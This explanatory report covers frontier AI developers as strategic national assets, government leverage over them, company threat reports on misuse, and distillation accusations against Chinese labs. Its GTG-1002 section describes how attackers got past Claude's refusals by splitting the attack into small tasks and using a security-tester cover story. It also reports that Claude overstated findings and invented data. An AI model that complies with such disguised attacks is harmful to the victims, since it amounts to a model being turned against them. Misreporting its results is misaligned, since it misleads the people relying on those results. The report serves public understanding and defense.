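# Frontier AI developers as strategic national assets: commercial incentives, security concerns and government protection

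## Why a government might treat an AI company as a strategic asset

A frontier AI developer, or lab, is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. Examples include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. These companies sell their models to businesses and the public, but the same models can also find security holes in computer systems, sift intelligence and help with defense planning. Armed forces and intelligence agencies therefore want to use them and to keep rival states from getting the best ones.

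Since 2023 the US government has demanded information from frontier developers, used their products, worked with them against foreign spies and, in June 2026, caused two leading models to go offline. By September 2026, *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) described advanced AI as having moved from commercial software to technologies "viewed as strategic national assets". A strategic asset, in this sense, is something so important to a nation's power or security that the state will not leave it to the market alone.

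### What a frontier developer owns

A 2025 California law, reproduced as *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later rounds of fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common AI processor, would need about a month to perform 10^26 operations.

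Training an AI model produces a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model without paying for the training and without the safeguards that the developer builds around its own service.

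The developer also knows from its research how to select data, how to keep a long training run stable, and which promising ideas turned out not to work. Much of this knowledge is in the heads of the staff, who can resign and take it to a competitor.

Computing power is a different kind of possession, because the developer often does not own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated how much capacity five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, expressed as an equivalent number of H100 chips:

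| Developer | Median estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The cost of this capacity largely explains why so few companies are at the frontier. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The largest labs are planning projects that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, amounts that Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes as substantially beyond their current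 profits. A newcomer would have to raise such sums from investors before it had a product.

Chips are only part of the explanation. Epoch AI calculated in a separate analysis that the five developers together probably had access to less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world total, and much of that serves cloud customers and recommendation systems. Companies that do not train leading models also have plenty of hardware, which suggests that methods and staff are scarce too.

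### Ding and Dafoe's formula

In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021), the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe note that calling an asset "strategic" brings it money and official attention, yet the term has no agreed meaning. They propose that decision makers use it for assets with important "rivalrous externalities". An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision. It is rivalrous, roughly, when it helps or harms one nation relative to its competitors. An asset can be expensive and scarce, as luxury yachts are, without being strategic.

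Ding and Dafoe express this as a product of three factors:

strategic level of an asset = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's military or economic usefulness. Externality is the extent to which its costs and benefits fall outside the firm or military organization that makes decisions about it, so that the organization, left to itself, will do too much or too little. Nationalization is the degree to which these outside effects stay within one nation instead of spreading to everyone; the term does not refer to state ownership here.

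Because the factors are multiplied, a score near zero on any one of them makes the product low. Bread is vital, but bakers have enough reason to bake it, so its externality is low. A mathematical theorem published in an open journal may benefit millions of people who never paid for it, but those benefits aren't confined to one country.

The externality factor bears most directly on AI security. Suppose the theft of a developer's model weights would cost the developer $2 billion in lost business and the rest of the country $8 billion in cyberattacks and lost military advantage. A $500 million security program would lower the chance of theft by ten percentage points. The program is worth $200 million to the developer, so even a careful and loyal manager who looks only at the company's accounts would turn it down. It is worth $1 billion to the country as a whole, including the developer, because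 most of the loss from a theft would fall on others.

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". California's act goes only a little way in that direction. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but they must report a theft of weights to the state only if it results in death or bodily injury, which quiet espionage probably would not cause.

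### Three ways an asset becomes strategic

Ding and Dafoe distinguish three forms of rivalrous externality, which they call cumulative, infrastructure and dependency logics.

The cumulative logic applies where an advantage builds on itself. Experience with one generation of a technology makes the next one cheaper and better, and latecomers face high barriers. A firm may then invest less than the nation would like, or sell its know-how abroad too readily, because it does not count what the nation loses by dropping out of the field. One case in the article is the Avon, a British jet engine of the 1950s. Rolls-Royce first ran it in 1947, and it later powered the Canberra bomber, the Hunter fighter and later versions of the Comet airliner. The engineers' experience with its compressors and turbine blades helped with later engines, and a country without such engineers could not easily buy its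 way into the field.

Railways illustrate the infrastructure logic, in which an asset raises the performance of many other parts of the economy or the armed forces. They increase the output of factories along the line, and they allowed Prussia to move its armies quickly to the French border in 1870. A railway company collects fares and freight charges but cannot charge for these wider benefits, so it may build fewer lines than the country could use.

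The dependency logic concerns supplies that a foreign power could cut off and that buyers could not quickly replace. Ding and Dafoe's second case, the US-Japan technological rivalry of the late 1980s, includes an example. American computer makers bought Japanese memory chips because they were good and cheap, and no single buyer had reason to worry that the country as a whole, including its weapons manufacturers, was coming to rely on foreign factories. That reliance worried the US Defense Department, which from 1988 put about $100 million a year into Sematech, a consortium of American chipmakers, to keep manufacturing skills at home.

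A frontier developer fits all of these descriptions to some extent. It accumulates methods and staff. Its models can serve as infrastructure, for instance when they find flaws in software that thousands of other organizations use. Dependency is more complicated, because the state can come to depend on the company itself, a domestic supplier that might cut it off. Built In's *What Happens When Private AI Becomes National Infrastructure?* (2026), a commentary on the US government's quarrel with Anthropic, points out that a defense ministry can see a vulnerability in limits on use that the vendor regards as ordinary product policy.

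### The weights of a leading model and an ordinary chatbot

The formula is easier to judge with numbers in it. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are invented for illustration.

| Asset | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a leading model, still secret | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| The same weights, once rivals can download an equally good model | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
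| A popular chatbot application | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

The chatbot application consists of an interface, user accounts and billing, on top of a model that another company may have trained. Its importance score is fairly high because millions of people may like it. But its owner collects most of the value through subscriptions and bears most of the loss if the service fails, its users are spread across many countries, and a competitor could offer something similar within months. Raising its importance to 1 would therefore increase the product only to 0.02. If the scores were added instead of multiplied, a sufficiently popular app would appear to deserve state protection.

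Secret model weights are a strong candidate for government protection because they are useful for attacking and defending computer networks, and because most of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company, largely by letting a rival state catch up. The rival's gain would be short-lived, because some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone may download, and these soon reach similar capabilities. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general capability index. In October, Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the strongest closed systems can repair their networks before similar abilities become available without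 the same safeguards.

A model's weights lose value over time. A theft in the first weeks could matter a great deal, but the same theft a year later might give the thief little that was not already free. The ability to produce the next model keeps its value, and it depends on the company's people, methods and chips. A government therefore has reason to be concerned with the company as well as the weights.

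Ding and Dafoe concede that their framework cannot settle disputes about what is strategic. Two officials could fill in the table quite differently, but they would know what they disagreed about. One who expects open models to fall further behind would give the weights a higher score for nationalization, while one who thinks developers already have strong commercial reasons to prevent theft would lower the score for externality.

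### Protection, support, restriction and compulsion

An externality gives a state a reason to act without telling it how. Its options fall into four groups.

In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, announced that it was working with AI labs to defend them against foreign intelligence services. The agency said these services "are actively targeting" the labs' "models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

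Government support means helping a company grow. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites the Trump administration's purchase of a stake in the chipmaker Intel as a precedent when discussing whether the government might buy stakes in AI labs.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that two of the most capable American models "went dark worldwide" for 18 days in June 2026 because of US government restrictions.

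In a 2023 executive order, President Joe Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require developers of powerful AI models to give the government their safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. President Donald Trump revoked the order in 2025.

An export control is a legal limit on passing goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign persons. The best-known examples in AI are the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Under US rules, sharing a controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. If a lab has researchers and customers from many countries, a control on the model itself could therefore affect who may work on it as well as who may buy it.

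The four kinds of action overlap in practice. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael, a senior Defense Department official, vowed in an interview to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government. An export control is formally a restriction, but the threat of one can make a company do something that no law requires.

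### What each side stands to gain and lose

AI companies attract the government because they can give it access to their models. According to the Cairo Review, the US government wants the best available models inside its own secure systems, on terms it can shape, and early knowledge of what new models can do. It can get much of this without buying the companies or taking on their debts.

AI companies need things that governments control. The Cairo Review lists chips, electric power, permits, government purchases and access to foreign markets. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August 2026 technology companies were pitching safety ideas to the White House partly to keep receiving federal contracts. Government help against foreign spies is also valuable, since few companies know as much about foreign intelligence agencies as their own government's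 agencies do. Measures against foreign competitors, such as the limits on chip sales to China, can protect a developer's market as well as the nation's lead in AI.

Strategic status also has drawbacks, which vary by company. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, noted in 2025 that the chip controls holding back Chinese developers had closed off a large market to Nvidia and angered the cloud company Oracle. Foreign customers may hesitate to build on a product that Washington can switch off. The Cairo Review predicts that open models, particularly Chinese ones, will become more attractive each time the United States shows its leverage over model releases. Employees may also object. Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, and Google adopted a ban on the use of its technology for weapons. It dropped the ban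 in February 2025 while employees were still protesting.

The effects on a company's speed and independence are harder to measure. A 2026 executive order created a voluntary 30-day process for giving the government access to a model before release, and some AI executives reportedly now believe they are expected to provide it. A company that accepts public contracts and protection may also find it harder to refuse government requests. Anthropic supplied the US government but ruled out two uses, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. This led to an open conflict with the Pentagon.

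Critics suspect that companies exaggerate foreign threats to be treated as strategic assets, because that status is so valuable. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of an AI arms race with China wins American firms government support and lets them portray any call for accountability as harmful to the national interest. Industry has used the arms race argument against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. OpenAI has claimed that a broad right to train on copyrighted material is a matter of national security.

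A company's commercial interest in a claim is a good reason to look for other evidence, but it does not show that the claim is wrong. When Anthropic warned that its Mythos Preview model was unusually capable at hacking, the warning also advertised the product. AISI, which does not sell models, supported that warning when it reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began.

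AISI's tests, however, provide evidence only about what the models can do. For evidence about who is trying to steal them, the public depends far more on the companies and on intelligence agencies, and the agencies have their own interests. In its statement about foreign spies, for example, the NSA also denied reports that it was slowing down the labs' work, as Lotz shows.

Even a well-documented threat justifies only the measures that would reduce it. Foreign spies are a reason to guard model weights and screen visitors, but they seem irrelevant to copyright. The Cairo Review similarly argues that Anthropic conflates the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety governance with the claim that the United States should keep a decisive advantage over China. A reader can accept the first claim and doubt the second. The Review warns that Beijing, hearing both at once, will conclude that American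 labs are in effect part of a national security project, and that both governments will then tighten their ties to their own developers.

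## How AI companies report state hackers and criminals using their models

Much of the public evidence that spies and criminals use American AI models comes from the companies that sell the models. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic publish threat reports, which describe the hostile users or attackers they have found and how they responded. Companies may have to report some incidents to governments, but they publish threat reports voluntarily and decide which cases to describe and how much evidence to show.

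Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case, which involved a group the company labelled GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's term for people it has caught abusing AI.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code, its tool for letting Claude write software and run commands. The company judged that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind it. The operators used Claude to target roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that a few of the break-ins succeeded.

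The operators chose the targets and built a program that broke each attack into small jobs for separate copies of Claude. Checking whether a password works, for example, can look like routine security work to a model that has no other information. The operators also told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. Claude then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. After a break-in, it tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the copied data by intelligence value. Humans approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking into it, and made the final decision about which data to take.

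Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, meaning the hands-on tasks rather than choosing targets and approving steps. It based the estimate on the pace and volume of requests, which reached several operations per second, too fast for a person typing each command. But Anthropic did not define a unit of work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, which included making the decision to attack. That would put the human share of the time between 1 and 14 percent.

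Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They mostly used standard open-source security-testing programs, and wrote their own code mainly to connect Claude to them.

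Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It notified affected organizations "as appropriate" and shared information with the authorities and industry partners, without naming any of them publicly. Anthropic published the report in November, about two months after it first detected the operation.

### From detection to publication

Detection usually starts with software, because there are too many conversations for staff to read. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are programs that sort requests by how dangerous they look, and probes, which search for warning signs in the model's internal activity. GTG-1002 used a cover story to get around Claude's training to refuse harmful requests, but the group's sustained activity eventually triggered an alert. Outsiders also provide leads. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026)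 credits a tip from INPACT and its All Eyes on Wagner project, which track Russian mercenaries, with exposing a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

Investigators next look for other accounts that the same people control. Shared web hosting, reused instructions and similar habits can connect accounts that seem unrelated. In 2026 Anthropic traced about 70 supposedly independent news sites to a single account and then to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. This work is harder when attackers steal API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the model provider, because their activity is then charged to the customer and appears to be the customer's own. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys.

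Companies then attribute the activity, stating who they think was behind it and how confident they are. Anthropic linked a group it calls GTG-20006 to Russian intelligence because one operator spoke Russian, the group pursued Ukrainian and European military and diplomatic targets, and its methods were consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic gave no reasons for its conclusion about GTG-1002, and in September 2026 it described that campaign more cautiously, as "suspected" state-sponsored.

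Anthropic now considers an operation's sophistication an unreliable sign of state backing, because AI lets small groups do work that once needed a large team. Its September report describes one ambiguous case, in which a group in Changsha, China, targeted roughly fifty organizations and searched around the clock for unknown flaws in security products. Two of its members were undergraduates. The group collected material on foreign militaries that a government would want, but it concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China. Anthropic called the operation espionage but named no government sponsor.

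Banning attackers' accounts early stops some of the harm but warns the attackers, who may open new accounts or switch to another company's model. Waiting may let investigators find more accounts and victims, but the attack continues in the meantime. A ban also doesn't remove the attackers' existing access to victims' systems. Anthropic saw evidence that GTG-1002 had handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Only the victims could shut those teams out, so notifying victims promptly may do more good than the ban.

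At this stage a developer can see things that nobody else can. It can read the attackers' instructions and the model's replies, and it can follow one group across many victims at once, while each victim sees only its own network. It may also see a propaganda campaign being planned, before any social media company has posts to examine.

Anthropic acknowledged that it can see only how Claude is used. It cannot see what attackers do by hand or with a competitor's model, and it learns about a victim's network mainly from what the attackers give Claude. For influence operations, it relies on public sources and other companies' data to find out what happened to content after it left its platform.

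### What the companies reported in 2026

OpenAI's reports concentrate on scams and covert influence operations. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) covers romance scams, several influence campaigns and a Chinese operation under the heading "cyber special operations". In October the company banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the Russians set up a fake research center and recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the center published was these employees' own research.

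OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One group produced comments and images claiming that AI data centers were raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI has a direct interest in this debate because it needs many new data centers. The company called the debate legitimate, and it may well be right about the accounts, but a complaint isn't false just because a foreign campaign repeats it.

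Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series by the Google Threat Intelligence Group, draws on activity in Google's Gemini models, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins for clients. These sources give Google a wider view than a company that sees only its own chatbot. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) summarizes the September edition, which names groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea that used AI to study targets, write deceptive messages, develop malware and support cryptocurrency theft. Google disables the accounts and projects it identifies, and also tries to block distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

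Microsoft sees attacks from the targets' side, through its customers' computers and email accounts. In July 2026 its threat intelligence team described a method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel WiFi, and named it CaptiveCrunch. Two months later Anthropic connected the same method to GTG-20006, so the two companies had described parts of the same activity using different evidence.

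Anthropic's September report covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse and weapons development. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists China, Russia, Iran and Yemen among the countries involved. Anthropic separately published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of these accounts used AI to build attack tools, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

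| Company | What it can observe | What it mainly counts or describes | Actors and crimes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use of its own models | Named operations and groups of banned accounts | Russian, Chinese and Iranian influence campaigns; scams |
| Google | Use of Gemini, and break-ins at Mandiant's clients | Hacking groups, methods and exploited software flaws | Chinese, Iranian and North Korean groups; theft of passwords and cryptocurrency |
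| Microsoft | Attacks on its customers' devices and accounts | An attack method (CaptiveCrunch) | Data theft through hotel WiFi, which Anthropic tied to a Russian group |
| Anthropic | Use of Claude | Case studies, plus 832 banned accounts | Russian, Chinese, Iranian and Yemeni cases; extortion, fraud and commercial spyware |

### New abilities or more speed

Anthropic calls the extra capability that AI gives an attacker "uplift", and judges it by speed, scale and depth. Measuring uplift properly would mean comparing what the attackers did with what they would have done without AI. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so every statement about uplift is partly a guess.

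The evidence suggests that AI has mostly made already competent groups faster. Google wrote in February 2026 that attackers had become more productive at studying targets, deceiving people and writing malware. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes hackers and a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that used AI to carry out their existing routines faster and with fewer errors. SecurityWeek describes a later case in which criminals known as TeamPCP used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. Anthropic found that none of the cyber operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique.

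Techniques that professionals have long used can still be new to the person using them. The French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organizations and broke into at least 14. The same person used tens of millions of stolen records to build a search engine for looking up people connected with a political movement, which would probably have taken a team before AI.

There are also signs of new technical abilities. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented that by discovering the exploit. The Changsha group's automated research produced more than a dozen possible zero-day findings in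 one month.

Enough speed can also make detection less useful to defenders. GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. If they did, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until it went undetected. Defenders used to gain time by updating their products to detect a new tool, because attackers then had to build another by hand. They gain much less time if the replacement is ready the same day.

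AI has helped propagandists less, since they can produce more text but still have to find readers. The French advertising agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified attracted little visible response. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) likewise describes an elaborate fake think tank that apparently reached only small audiences. The operations in Anthropic's report with the largest real audiences already had state radio or television to carry their material.

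### Why the counts do not add up

The companies count different things. Anthropic's 832 accounts could represent far fewer than 832 people, because one person can open dozens of accounts. Someone can also use a single account to attack dozens of organizations. Adding the companies' totals together could count some groups twice, because a group caught by two companies appears in both reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different points in one operation.

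Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were the most notable and novel, and warned that they "aren't typical misuse". They therefore don't show that most abuse of Claude involves intelligence services.

A rising number of bans may mean only that a company has become better at catching people. Suppose 1,000 accounts abuse a model one year and the company catches 20 percent of them. The next year only 800 accounts abuse it, but the company has better tools and catches half. The number of bans doubles from 200 to 400, while the number of abusive accounts falls by a fifth. Changes in the number of customers or investigators can also distort the comparison.

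Counts from outside the AI companies' platforms have other problems. *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026) presents a rise in exploited zero-day flaws as evidence of growing AI-driven attacks. It reports more than 20 in August 2026, compared with an average of eight per month a year earlier. But the count includes flaws that attackers may have found without AI, and the comparison is between a single month and an average.

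A finding of no misuse is no easier to interpret. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no malicious use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and pointed to their safeguards. The safeguards may be the reason, but the models were on sale for only part of the period, and investigators can count only the abuse they detect.

### Evidence and marketing in the GTG-1002 report

Critics of the November 2025 report objected that outsiders could not check it and that it served Anthropic's interests. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the report that he was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that favor the companies pressing for them. LeCun said their aim was to regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta released such models, so it also had an interest in the argument.

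The objection that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account is largely right. When security companies describe an attack, they often publish indicators of compromise: internet addresses, domain names or digital fingerprints of malicious files that other organizations can look for in their own records. Anthropic published none for GTG-1002. It also named no victims, which is common, and reproduced no prompts. Fingerprints would have been of limited use because the attackers relied on widely available tools, but internet addresses could have let possible victims search their logs. Withholding these details may have protected a government investigation, though Anthropic did not say so.

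On the second objection, parts of the report do read like promotion. Anthropic emphasized that the case was the first of its kind, argued that the abilities Claude had shown in the attack made it "crucial for cyber defense", and mentioned that its own investigators had used Claude extensively. But a company inventing a flattering story would have little reason to include a cover story that fooled its model, or passwords that did not work. Those admissions make the account more believable, though outsiders can't tell from them whether the group worked for the Chinese state.

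Anthropic said it published to help industry, governments and researchers strengthen their defenses, and it had told victims and authorities privately. Its later reporting goes further toward meeting the criticism. The September 2026 report, which is 154 pages long according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, names malware and includes internet addresses and domains for several cases. It also contains snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Even so, The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it without question.

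Later evidence from outside Anthropic shows that the method it described in 2025 is in use. *ARTEX and Friends*, published by Google and Mandiant in October 2026, gives guidance on defending against intruders who use ARTEX and similar systems of AI agents. As Kidwai describes these systems, the user supplies a target and an objective, and a planning agent divides the work among other agents, much as GTG-1002's software did. This does not confirm who ran GTG-1002, how many of its break-ins succeeded or how much of the work Claude did.

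### Hersman's proposal for a fusion center

An outside body with access to both company records and government intelligence could check some of these claims without publishing sensitive details. In July 2026, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argued for an AI threat fusion center. Rebecca Hersman is a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which deals with weapons of mass destruction. A fusion center is an office where organizations combine information they would otherwise hold separately. The United States created many after the September 11, 2001, attacks to connect federal agencies with state and local police.

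Hersman starts with the dispute in June 2026 over two Anthropic models that the government forced offline. The government and the company had no shared set of facts or routine for working together, and they made up the rules as they went. Hersman expects the next such crisis to involve biology. Cyberattacks are common, and companies and agencies already have some channels for discussing them. But known cases of biological misuse are rare, the relevant intelligence is highly classified, and there is no established way to share it with AI companies.

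Hersman cites two similar proposals. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants a single federal point for combining information on AI risks, and the Center for a New American Security recommends more sharing with industry. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues that information should flow in both directions. It notes that a Senate working group suggested an information sharing and analysis center for AI. Companies in other industries already use such centers to exchange warnings.

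Such a center could do more than voluntary threat reports, which pass information in one direction, usually months after the event, and include only what the publisher is willing to reveal. CSET points out that companies may hesitate to report harmful incidents for fear of damaging their reputations. Government analysts could compare a developer's account records with intercepted communications to test attributions such as the one for GTG-1002. If several developers took part, the center could recognize the same group on different platforms and count it once. Agencies could also tell companies what to look for before an attack, although CSET acknowledges that some intelligence would reveal too much about its sources.

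The records, however, include private customers' conversations, so a center would need strict limits on what companies may hand over without a court order. In 2012 a US Senate subcommittee found that the earlier fusion centers had often produced poor intelligence and had sometimes endangered civil liberties.

Companies would also have reasons to withhold findings. Hersman thinks trust between the government and AI developers is low, partly because the government's actions in June seemed punitive and arbitrary. A developer may fear that if it reports an early, uncertain finding about its own model, officials will use the finding to take the model off the market.

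## Chinese developers accused of copying American models through their outputs

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of secretly using Claude to train competing models. Its threat reports had described hackers and propagandists who mostly harmed other people, whereas this accusation was against commercial rivals for harming Anthropic itself.

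### How distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer that wants a better programming model might send the teacher 100,000 programming problems, store the solutions, run them to discard those that fail, and train the student on the rest. Training changes the student's weights so that the teacher's answers become more probable. Models write in small pieces of text called tokens, and for an answer with tokens t1 to tn the training reduces this quantity:

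loss = −[log p(t1 | question) + log p(t2 | question, t1) + … + log p(tn | question, t1, …, tn−1)]

Here p is the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher generated. If p is close to 1 for every token in the answer, the loss is near zero and the student learns little from that answer.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that developers can use distillation at several stages of training. For example, the teacher model, the one being copied, can write practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from its scores. The teacher can also score the attempts.

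Frontier developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accepts that the method is legitimate but objects to how competitors obtained Claude's outputs. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and its terms forbid customers from using Claude's outputs to build competing models. A Chinese lab that wants to train on those outputs therefore has to hide its identity.

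Most labs get access to the models through resellers known as transfer stations. The resellers open thousands of accounts under false names, often with stolen credit cards or API keys, and spread the requests among them. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Some resellers also save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them as training data.

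A single request in such a campaign may look harmless. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning, a request any business might make. Anthropic becomes suspicious when variations of the request arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

### What the student learns

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the whole model immediately, while distillation captures only a sample of its behavior. A distiller still needs a base model, chips and engineers to turn that sample into a product, and cannot query a model that its developer keeps internal. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use.

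A sample of a model's outputs can still greatly improve another model. DeepSeek tested this with its own R1, a model trained to reason at length and released in January 2025. It fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples, mostly R1's reasoning. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a 2024 American mathematics contest, compared with 47 percent for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, without examples from another model.

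The most valuable part of an answer is the reasoning trace, which a model writes before its final answer. American developers usually hide the trace or show customers a summary. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's defenses, the company trained one student model on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries. The first scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and the second scored 71.8 percent. The 8.6-point gap is the benefit of full traces over summaries. Measuring the total gain from distillation would require the student's score before distillation.

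*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI obtained a similar result in coding and defensive security. After fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning, its student models did better with exact traces than with summaries. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) found that with further training, data easily obtained from current services can improve a student model's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces do. If that also holds at the scale of the largest models, hiding the traces makes copying more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

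Distillation does not copy the safeguards that a developer builds around its model. Anthropic also reported that distillation can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected conversations contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. This is the company's main argument that distillation threatens national security as well as its own sales.

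### The accusations of February 2026

Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It gave the number of exchanges for each company but not the number of accounts, except to say that Moonshot used "hundreds".

| Developer | Exchanges | What the campaign sought | Evidence for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
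| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Metadata, infrastructure and MiniMax's public product schedule |

DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. That number was small compared with the 800,000 examples in its own experiment, but not negligible. Some of its requests asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Others asked for replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders that would pass Chinese censorship, probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from those subjects.

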